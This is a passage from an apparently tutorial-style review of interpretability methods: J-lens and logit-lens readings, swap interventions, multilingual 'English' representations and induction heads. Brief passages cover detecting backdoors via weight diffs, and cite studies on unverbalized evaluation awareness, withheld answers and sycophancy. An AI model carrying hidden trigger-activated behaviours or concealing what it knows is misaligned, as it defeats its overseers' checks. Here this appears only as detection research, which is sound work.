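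The name "J-lens" also covers several slightly different versions of the tool. Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer by default on Sonnet 4.5, because including the last one sometimes adds noise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used 300 passages from Wikipedia and followed the published code in skipping the first 16 positions of each. These choices don't seem to matter much, since in the original tests a lens averaged over as few as ten prompts beat both older lenses.

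### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, where each prompt has a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets covered two-step factual questions, arithmetic, prompts in other languages, rhyming verse, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed concept. They counted a hit if the intermediate word was among a lens's top k words at any layer, and summarised the hit rate over a range of k.

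The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was large on four of them but modest on the unnamed concepts and the two-step questions, which are the closest match to the champagne prompt. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing on the verse and the unnamed concepts. In those sets the readings came from a line break and a full stop, where the next token carries little information about the content. Erasing J-lens directions on the two-step questions also changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the directions of either other lens. But the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token and the J-lens was the worst, so a lens that predicts the output well can evidently still be poor at showing the intermediate steps.

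The scoring has two weaknesses. It counts how often an expected word appears but not how often a word appears when the model isn't using it, so the false-positive rate, which matters most for the champagne question, is unknown. It also assumes that the model computes the chosen intermediate, which is disputed for some two-step questions.

Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that most of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens comes from including future tokens. When the J-lens counts only effects on the current position, it does only slightly better than the logit lens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model is unlikely to output "basketball" straight after "Jordan" but quite likely to output it soon. The logit lens may miss "basketball" because it covers only the next word, whereas the J-lens covers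 anything the activation makes the model likely to output from there on. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar description mathematically, treating the J-lens reading as an expectation over future outputs.

Nanda adds the qualification that the original team found the current-position version better than the logit lens in earlier layers too. The scoring would barely reflect this advantage, because an intermediate often remains visible in later layers, where the logit lens works well. Still, the future-token reading makes "France" at the word "champagne" less impressive, because text that mentions champagne often mentions France soon afterwards. A model that was only preparing to mention France would produce much the same result.

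The results also haven't fully replicated on every model. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two collaborators reproduced the results on other languages and misspellings but not those on verse and arithmetic, possibly because their setup had mistakes or the model was weaker. A separate post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure to replicate on that model.

### Four ways to misread a lens

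If the lens uses the wrong coordinates, a blank or garbled reading is not evidence about what the layer contains. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its R-lens makes a few changes to how the J-lens passes derivatives backwards through the network, intended to stop errors from building up, and leaves the model and its activations unchanged. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens displays "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The improvement grew with model size and was absent on the smallest models.

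So an empty J-lens reading doesn't show that the model hasn't yet represented France, and "Japan" at layer 2 may not mean that it has already represented Japan. Both lenses use derivatives of everything that happens after the layer in question. If later layers generally respond to a stronger sushi direction by making "Japan" more likely, the averaged derivative will translate that direction into "Japan", even if the layer represents only sushi. This is a milder form of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to later layers' results. The best control for the blank readings is an independent estimate of what the layer represents. The R-lens post used small classifiers trained to tell ten concepts apart and noted the first layer at which they succeeded almost perfectly. To test for the opposite error, a researcher can check whether "Japan" appears just as early and as strongly at "sushi" in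 sentences that have nothing to do with countries.

Some words also have a head start. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the J-lens score of a word w, before the softmax, as an inner product divided by a scale:

score(w) = ⟨v_w, h_ℓ⟩ / r = |v_w| |h_ℓ| cos θ_w / r

Here v_w is the lens vector for the word, θ_w is the angle between it and the activation, and r is the same for every word, so the ranking depends only on |v_w| and θ_w. Suppose the vector for "France" has length 1 and a cosine of 0.30 with the activation, while the vector for a more common word has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.22. Then |v_w| cos θ_w is 0.33 for the common word and 0.30 for "France", so the common word ranks higher even though the activation points more towards "France". Nanda suspects that something like this partly explains the finding that models represent foreign-language text in English.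 English tokens may have slightly longer vectors because they are more frequent, which would bias a list of top words towards English whatever the model was doing.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran into a related problem while looking for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared each backdoored model with the model it came from and decoded the difference in their weights into words. Within single layers, the J-lens improved the typical rank of the word that revealed the backdoor in 10 of 12 settings, but it seldom helped once they combined the layers, because the same unrelated words recurred across layers. One remedy is to rank words by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Another is to subtract each word's average score on unrelated text, so that only unusual scores count. For the champagne prompt, comparing "France" with "Italy"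 and "Spain" would also help, as would then swapping in "prosecco" to see whether "Italy" replaces "France".

The most instructive control in that study was a second model for each backdoor, fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the backdoored model only with the original model, two results looked like successful detections. One was a high rank for the trigger, but the trigger ranked just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method had found what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, which wasn't necessarily a backdoor.

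A lens also has only one vector for each token, so it can't display a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "photosynthesis" when the model's vocabulary splits the word. Gurnee and colleagues found that on a question that depends on photosynthesis, the J-lens's best result was the fragment "phot". Across 126 two-step questions with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token intermediates and much worse on longer ones.

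Their partial fix is a template lens. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtract the average for other words and adjust for correlations between dimensions. This gives a vector for a word of any length, and the hit rate was roughly the same for words of one to four tokens. But a template is a kind of fitted predictor, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips to the answer. A few of its words also appear constantly for no apparent reason. A simpler control is to check how the tokenizer splits a concept before applying the lens, and to leave the concept out of the count if it has no single token. France is an unusually easy intermediate step to detect in this respect, while Liechtenstein might never appear.

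The last error occurs when a researcher accepts too many different words as evidence. The champagne prompt has about ten tokens, so with 25 layers and ten words per reading, a full display has 2,500 slots. The words that would look like evidence for a France step include "French", "Europe" and "Reims". Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such words and each has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a given top ten by accident. If the 250 readings were independent, at least one would contain such a word 92% of the time. If only "France" counted, the figure would be 22%.

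The choice of word list or rank cut-off can also change a published result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores to predict when a model would emit a certain marker. The median score on four benchmarks was 0.531 with one word list, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.717 with a longer list. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for correct answers that a model holds but doesn't give, and counted an answer as present if it ranked in the top ten. The J-lens found such answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. On the four prompts that account for the difference, the correct word ranked 8th or 9th on one lens and between 17th and 21st on the other, so a top-25 cut-off would have removed the disagreement.

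The control is to write down the word, position, range of layers and cut-off before looking, then apply the same rule to control words and to prompts where the word should be absent. Researchers who want to explore first can use one set of prompts for that and count matches on another. Publishing the ranks, as well as whether each word met the cut-off, lets readers try their own cut-off.

### When the assumption is about the model

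Methods built on lens readings assume that the readings develop similarly across models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested this assumption on a larger scale than the original studies. It evaluated three methods for steering a model's behaviour without retraining it. Two are based on activation patching and were tested on up to 36 models from 14 families. The third, DoLa, uses lens readings and was tested on ten models from seven families.

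DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It applies the logit lens to an earlier layer, compares the resulting probabilities with the final layer's, and favours the tokens whose probability has risen the most. This makes sense if factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, so that the probability of a true answer is still rising after that of a merely plausible one has levelled off. The DoLa paper reports results only on the first Llama models.

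TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On its questions with a single right answer, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. On a second benchmark, Pythia lost three points. These were the best results after a search over settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

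Da Silva and colleagues plotted the lens probabilities layer by layer and saw little gradual build-up. The probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing with earlier layers does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In OLMo, this late jump appeared early in pretraining. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the top token already had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. The researchers examined architecture, the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size and several other features but found no pattern that explained the differences between models.

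They conclude that the assumption of gradual knowledge is flawed. That may be right, but logit lens results are weak evidence for it. We would also expect a late jump if a model built up its answer gradually in coordinates that the lens can't decode until near the end, as seems to happen in GPT-Neo. Running the tuned lens or the J-lens on the same models would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a layer range or trajectory found in one model may not hold in another.

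### What a reading supports on its own

With the controls in place, a lens reading can support the claim, for example, that at layer 20, at the last token of the champagne prompt, the activation favours "France" over other countries, and does so more than on matched prompts where France is irrelevant. The J-lens also supports the claim that, on average over ordinary text, strengthening the "France" direction makes the model more likely to output "France" now or later. This evidence still shows only that France is present, with some information about how the model could express it.

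Some experimental evidence suggests that lens directions affect a model's output. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) strengthened individual concepts inside four models and checked whether the models then wrote about them. For simple, concrete topics, the logit lens and tuned lens did better than trained probes and other methods, though results varied with the concept and the model. However, strengthening a direction can make a model output "France" even if the model was not using that direction before the intervention.

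The order in which words first appear in a lens's readings may differ from the order in which the model computed them, because a word's first appearance depends on the lens as well as the model. "Japan" moved from layer 14 to layer 2 when only the lens changed. Each lens improves with depth at its own rate, and sooner for some words than for others. If "France" appears at layer 20 and "Paris" at layer 30, that order fits the two-step account, but the model could still have computed "Paris" first, or both at once.

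Agreement between two lenses does not settle such doubts, because both read the same activation, multiply by the same unembedding matrix, and must converge on the model's own prediction as they approach the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readings of the logit lens and J-lens were already growing more alike from about 60% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. If a general Frenchness in the activation raises the score for "France" under one lens in those later layers, it will very likely do so under the other.

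In the earlier invented example, a J-lens reading of "France" raised the probability of the two-step account from 50% to 56%. Suppose that, once the J-lens has displayed "France", the logit lens also displays it with probability 0.95 if the two-step account is true and 0.93 if the association account is true. The second reading raises the probability from 56% to 57%, whereas treating it as independent evidence would have raised it to 62%. Disagreement between the lenses can be more useful, since it at least shows that a result depends on the choice of lens.

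Agreement between a lens and a second method is stronger evidence when the second method doesn't go through the vocabulary. Nanda gives weight to a check in which the original team built concept vectors from average differences between activations and found that they worked in the same range of layers as the J-lens vectors. This makes it less likely that the unembedding matrix created the pattern.

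## From a lens reading to a causal test

A lens that shows "France" also supplies a vector for France, which a researcher can use to edit an activation as well as to read it. If "France" appears in the middle layers on the champagne prompt, replacing its vector with the one for Italy tests whether anything later in the network depends on it.

### Swapping two coordinates

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens vectors for the source word and the target word, here "France" and "Italy", and let V be the matrix with those two vectors as its columns. The edit to an activation h is

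c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of v_s and v_t whose sum is closest to h, and σ swaps them. If h contains 3 units of France and 0.5 of Italy, the result contains 0.5 of France and 3 of Italy. The part of h at right angles to both vectors does not change.

Multiplying this out gives a simpler form:

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example, the edit adds 2.5 times the difference between the Italy and France vectors. If h contains equal amounts of France and Italy, the edit does nothing, and if h contains less France than Italy, the edit pushes the activation towards France. A swap can therefore fail just because the lens vector poorly matches the model's own representation of France, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses France.

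The main test used 50 two-step factual questions with known intermediates. For each question, Gurnee and colleagues picked a random replacement from the same category as the true intermediate and made the swap at every token position. They counted a swap as a success only if the model's top output became the answer that fits the replacement. This happened on 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance, because an edit that only damaged the activation would hardly ever produce that answer.

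A related experiment helps explain the failures. The prompts named the concept explicitly, as in "the capital of France is", and varied the question. Swapping France for China made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words failed in all 48. Swaps were more likely to succeed when the source word's vector was strongly present before the edit, as the formula suggests.

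Deleting directions gives a rough idea of how much the unedited model depends on them. The same team removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell.

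### One Frenchness or two steps

None of this yet rules out the association account, in which a general Frenchness combines with "is a capital city" to give Paris. Write f and i for Frenchness and its Italian equivalent, k for "is a country" and p for "is a capital city". In its simplest form, the account says that

v_France = f + k and v_Italy = i + k

v_Paris = f + p and v_Rome = i + p

Subtracting within each line gives

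v_Italy − v_France = i − f = v_Rome − v_Paris

A swap moves the activation only along the difference between two vectors, so swapping France for Italy and swapping Paris for Rome would push it in the same direction. (If the two country vectors have equal lengths, and so do the two capital vectors, the swaps are identical.) The model would then answer "Rome" after the France swap without looking up a capital. The earlier invented calculation gave the swap a 0.1 chance of succeeding under the association account. If this algebra were exactly right, that chance would be about 0.8, as it is under the two-step account, and a successful swap would not change the odds between the two accounts.

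In a looser version, the vectors for France and Paris point in similar directions, but there is no "is a capital city" direction. Swapping France would then weakly approximate swapping Paris.

Comparing the two swaps at different depths can distinguish these possibilities. On the two-step account, some layers should represent France before the model has computed Paris. Swapping France in those layers changes whatever the model later computes from it. Swapping Paris there should do little, because the activation contains little of Paris to exchange and a later layer will write Paris in anyway. Nearer the output, only the Paris swap should work, because the France swap comes too late. If both words only reflect Frenchness, the two swaps should start working at the same depth. If the France swap merely approximates the Paris swap, it should be weaker at every depth.

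When Gurnee and colleagues ran this comparison on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda treats this as the main reason to reject both versions of the rival explanation, since swapping the intermediate was more effective in the relevant layers.

That seems right for most of the questions in the set, but the comparison has two weak points. It excludes the 30% of questions on which the swap failed. Intermediates and answers are also often different kinds of word, and the lens vectors evidently work much better for countries than for number words. An answer swap might therefore start working only in later layers because the lens represents the answer badly in the middle ones. A useful control would put the same words in both roles, with "France" as the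 intermediate in some questions and the answer in others.

Arithmetic is a cleaner case. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the model has to compute 21 and then 42 to reach 49. When the team replaced 42 with 63 inside Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63 instead, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Overlap between the vectors for 63 and the answer can't easily explain this, because inserting the same number produced two different answers.

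### Directions that don't come from the lens

The France and Italy vectors come from the lens, so a fault in the lens could affect both the reading and the edit. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the intermediates' directions in another way for 90 two-step questions. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different cues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Varying the questions should keep any single answer from dominating the average, since prompts that imply France might ask for its capital, language or currency, but a general association with France would remain.

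They then split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

| What they swapped | Trials on which the answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The ordinary J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the new direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

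The small J-lens part therefore causes most of the effect, and even the remainder acts mainly by changing that part later. But the 61% is not fully independent of the lens, since the team used J-lens vectors to choose which part of each direction to swap.

Another arithmetic experiment does not use the lens to intervene. In Opus 4.5, the team changed an intermediate result by taking the average activation over prompts where it had a new value, subtracting the average over prompts where it had its true value, and adding the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 flipped the answer only around 71% of the way through the network. Changing 42 worked around 79%, and changing the final 49 worked only in the last few layers. The J-lens had ranked the three numbers first at about the same depths. If the numbers merely shared a direction, we would not expect changes to each one to work at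 different depths, in the order the sum requires. The experiment covers only one arithmetic expression, though, and finding three separate steps in a sum is limited evidence about the champagne example.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens averaged over 25 passages of 128 tokens. They measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda examined, but on the multi-step questions as a whole, swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate".

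Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Qwen had to be able to answer them without writing out any steps, and they included pairs like France and Paris, which may be linearly related as the association account describes. If so, the account is right about questions like the champagne prompt in this model, though it is wrong as a general theory of two-step questions.

How much the result counts against a France step depends on the layers involved. An answer swap that reaches the last few layers will nearly always work, whichever account is true, so it can have the higher overall success rate even if the intermediate swap works better in the middle layers. Equal success in the middle layers would be much stronger evidence against a France step. The failure may also have another cause, such as a weaker model or a noisier lens.

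For now, the evidence that Claude models answer two-step questions in two steps is fairly good. It is weaker when the intermediate is a country and the answer is its capital, since these are about as closely related as an intermediate and an answer can be. An average over 50 questions also doesn't show how a model handles any one of them. Testing the champagne prompt itself would mean running both swaps on it, layer by layer, and publishing the two curves.

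### English in the middle layers

Another lens observation has led many people to say that language models think in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90% English. One of their prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" (flower) with the translation missing. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the logit lens's probabilities for "flower" and 花 directly.

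In the first half of the network, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, although neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, with 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70.

At least three explanations fit this pattern:

- English is a working language. The model translates "fleur" into "flower", works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese.
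- The model works with concepts that belong to no language, but its concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one.
- The unembedding matrix favours English words, so a neutral activation looks English through the lens.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent a language-neutral concept that leans toward English. They measured how closely the activations align with the vectors for output words as a whole. On their scale, this alignment stayed around 20% while English dominated and rose to 30% only as Chinese took over. Much of the activation in the middle layers therefore has no bearing on the next word, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply encodes an English word. Later summaries are often less careful. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites the study as confirming that such models "implicitly reason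 in intermediate English-based latent spaces".

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of notes for a university course on interpretability, raises the possibility that the unembedding is biased, and also that the English readings are by-products that no later computation uses. Even a slightly longer unembedding vector could matter, because the softmax amplifies differences between logits. Suppose an activation of length 40 has a cosine of 0.25 with both the English word's vector, which has length 1.1, and the Chinese word's vector, which has length 1. Their logits are 11 and 10, so the lens gives the English word about 2.7 times the probability of the Chinese word.

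### What patching adds

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for the same information by intervening on the model's activations. They ran the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on a prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and copied the activation at the last token into a run that asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied one layer at a time and averaged the results over 200 such prompt pairs.

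| Layer they copied | What the model then output |
|---|---|
| Up to about 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| About 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

So by about layer 12, the activation already specifies the output language, and it specifies the word only a few layers later. The lens doesn't show this order. At layer 12 it displays neither word, and it goes on to favour English long after the activation specifies another language. The result counts against the popular view that the model works in English and switches to the output language only at the end. It doesn't rule out an English stage, since the activation could specify Chinese early and the model could still represent "flower" before producing the Chinese word. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that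 found the opposite order.

Their other main experiment took activations for the same word from prompts in several languages, averaged them, and inserted the average at the word the model had to translate. The model translated slightly better with the average than without it. If the model stored a separate French "book" and German "book", averaging should have garbled the meaning. The result was the same for models from several other families, including Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2.

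This is good evidence for a representation that languages share. Dumas and colleagues call it language-agnostic, but the result would be the same if the model worked in English. If it turned both "livre" and "Buch" into "book", averaging over input languages would keep "book" and cancel out the rest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against separate translation routes for each pair of languages than against an English stage.

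The J-lens swap has a similar blind spot. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), the lens displayed "big" and "bigger" in English. They swapped these for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The English-labelled directions are therefore not idle by-products. But Nanda expects that words for the same thing in two languages have similar vectors and differ mainly by a component for the language. Write b and l for the concepts of big and long, and e and z for English and Chinese. Then

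v_long − v_big = (l + e) − (b + e) = l − b

v_长 − v_大 = (l + z) − (b + z) = l − b

The language cancels out, just as "is a country" did for France and Italy. Under this assumption, swapping the English words edits the concept and leaves the language unchanged, so the swap would succeed under any of the three explanations. Nanda, who reproduced the multilingual results on Qwen, still leans towards thinking that English is the default format of the models in the study, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture.

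### The 2026 results

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several measures to the same activations in up to 12 models, including the logit lens and the tuned lens. A third measure models the activations that text in each language typically produces, then estimates which language a new activation most resembles, without using the unembedding matrix. The logit lens showed the most English. The resemblance measure showed considerably less, particularly between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, where an English working language ought to be easiest to detect.

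English was also weaker in the more multilingual models. In translation, it competed strongly with the target language in Llama 2, less in Aya 23, and least in Apertus. All three explanations predict this, since training mostly on English could produce an English stage, English-leaning concepts or an English-leaning unembedding. The disagreement between measures on the same activations is more informative because it suggests that at least some of the English in earlier results came from decoding into words. It also weakens the claim that multilingual models in general work in English.

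Bayazit and colleagues don't establish that their resemblance measure is the right one. They fitted it to text in each input language, which may bias it towards the language of the prompt, and the tuned lens may be biased towards the language of the answer. They ran no interventions and say they cannot tell which measure, if any, best reflects the model's computation.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses interventions and shows that small edits can miss an effect that larger ones reveal. When English was the target, replacing or shifting the whole activation at the last token, at the layer where the effect begins, put 76–97% of outputs into English. Editing only a few interpretable features at that layer left the rate at its normal 0–5%. The choice of English as the output language is therefore present at that layer, but none of the features the study identified carries it. This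 counts against a simple English switch in the middle of the network. For the same reason, a failed swap of two coordinates would be poor evidence that a layer has nothing to do with language. When the target was a closely related language instead, whole-activation edits at the same layer had almost no effect, perhaps because such languages differ from each other more subtly than they differ from English.

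Of the three explanations, English as a working language has lost the most support. The other two are compatible with each other, and their balance probably varies by model. Distinctions that English lacks could further test the idea of an English stage. French separates "savoir" from "connaître" much as German separates "wissen" from "kennen", while English has "know" for both. A model translating French into German that passed along only the English word would have to guess which German verb to use.

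Both investigations needed the lens, mostly as a source of hypotheses. It gave Gurnee and colleagues the vectors to swap and a range of layers to try, and it revealed the English words that Dumas and colleagues set out to explain. Only the interventions could show that later layers respond to a change in the intermediate, or that Llama 2 determines the output language before the lens shows any relevant word. They did not fully resolve the France–Paris and English–Chinese questions, because an edit along a shared direction affects everything that shares that direction.

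## Pattern-completion probes and the case of induction heads

In a pattern-completion probe, researchers write a sequence with a repeated or rule-governed pattern, work out how a hypothesized mechanism would continue it, and check whether the model, or one of its heads, behaves that way. They design the prompt for the test, whereas with a lens they examine the activations that a given prompt produces. The best-studied probe has the form [A][B] … [A], where token A is followed by token B and appears again later. A model that continues the pattern outputs B.

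*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that attention heads called induction heads carry out this completion. It also proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

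The champagne prompt contains no repeated pair, so a model can't answer it by simple copying. But a model could complete "champagne: Paris, tequila: Mexico City, champagne:" by copying "Paris" from earlier in the prompt, without any information about France.

### How two heads complete the pattern

An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a vector computed at the current position, the query, with a vector computed at each earlier position, the key. In the sequence "lamp seven river lamp", a head that matched identical tokens would attend from the second "lamp" to the first. That is one position too early, because the token to copy is "seven", and nothing about "seven" itself identifies it as the right one.

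Two heads in different layers can solve this problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records which token was there. The residual stream at "seven" now also contains the information that "lamp" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" looks for a position that "lamp" preceded. It finds "seven", attends to it, and raises the logit for "seven".

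An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it differs from a stored table of word pairs.

GPT-2 seems to use another route. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Both routes produce the same attention pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which one a model uses. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs, although the core principle stays the same.

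### Scoring the model and scoring its heads

An output score measures how often the model produces B, or how much probability it gives B. This shows whether the model can complete the pattern, but not which parts of the model do so. Two head scores measure whether a particular head behaves like an induction head, one based on where the head attends and the other on what it outputs.

The first is the prefix-matching score. The researcher draws n random tokens, repeats the sequence once, and computes

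score = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_i A(n + i → i + 1), for i from 1 to n − 1

where A(p → q) is the share of its attention that the head gives position q when the model processes position p. With 50 tokens, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so an induction head there should attend to position 2. At position 52 it should attend to position 3, and so on until position 99, where it should attend to position 50.

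A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 on average, since each position would get 1/51 of its attention at position 51, falling to 1/99 at position 99. A perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A head could score 0.5 by always giving half its attention to the right position, or by giving all its attention to the right position for half the tokens and none for the rest, perhaps because it handles only some kinds of token. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. That threshold is far above chance, but the scores have no natural gap there, so researchers should publish the whole distribution.

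A head can attend to B without making B more likely, so the copying score measures how the head's output affects the logits. Olsson and colleagues multiply this output by the unembedding matrix, subtract the average logit, and keep only the positive values. The score is the attended token's share of the total across tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Some heads score high on one measure and low on the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They suspect that later layers process its output further, which the copying score would miss because it measures only a head's direct effect on the final logits. In their larger models, they also found a few heads that attend to the right token but make it less likely. The prefix-matching score alone would not distinguish these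 from induction heads.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows how the pair of scores can serve as a control. The study identified heads that seemed to process a user's stated opinion, but an induction head could produce the same result by copying a token from the opinion into the answer. To check for this, the study computed both scores for every head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a head as an induction head only if it was in the top 5% on each. By this criterion, the opinion heads were not induction heads.

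### The original case and its grades

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, this gap widened abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The probability assigned to the correct token was therefore at most about 1.2 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th before the change, and about 1.5 times as high after it. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same short period.

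"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" goes beyond evidence from timing by changing the architecture so that each key can include information about the previous token. This makes an induction head possible within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

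"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments that removed attention heads one at a time from small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Earlier work at Anthropic had traced the algorithm through the weights of a two-layer model of this kind, and there was no obvious alternative mechanism that could explain the in-context learning.

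For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies mostly on examples and an analogy. One head that copies random tokens also attends to the appropriate words when the model translates between English, French and German. Another handles lists such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. This head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The argument by analogy is that all the measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same too.

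They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes a table that rates the strength of the evidence for each claim by model type. It rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", which seems generous, since the paper has no ablations for those models. But the table makes it easy to see which claim each type of evidence supports. The paper leaves open whether large models behave like small ones.

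### Why rising together is weak evidence

Two abrupt changes are very unlikely to coincide in dozens of models by chance, but they could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may learn at this point to make its layers work together through the residual stream. Induction heads and many other mechanisms that need several heads could then all form at once. The experiment with altered keys doesn't fully exclude this, because easier access to the previous token could help other mechanisms as well. For the large models, they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so changes that seem simultaneous may have happened some time apart.

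Another difficulty is that their measure of in-context learning partly measures copying. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better during the window at completing later occurrences of "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would make this mistake, so the example is good evidence that induction contributes to the change. It also suggests that the late-token score improves largely because text repeats itself.

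Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of tokens in their training text completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context, so an induction head could have predicted them. When they recomputed the score using only tokens that copying could not predict, an ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The rise in the original score is therefore rather weak evidence about kinds of in-context learning that don't involve copying.

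### What ablation found in larger models

A few-shot prompt shows the model worked examples and then a new case, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, "Cairo", is not in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses tasks like this to compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

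A function vector is an activation that represents the task in the examples, here naming a country's capital. To find the heads that carry it, a researcher first averages a head's output over many normal prompts for the task. The next step is to shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and patch in the average. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

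score = P(Cairo | shuffled prompt, head set to its average) − P(Cairo | shuffled prompt)

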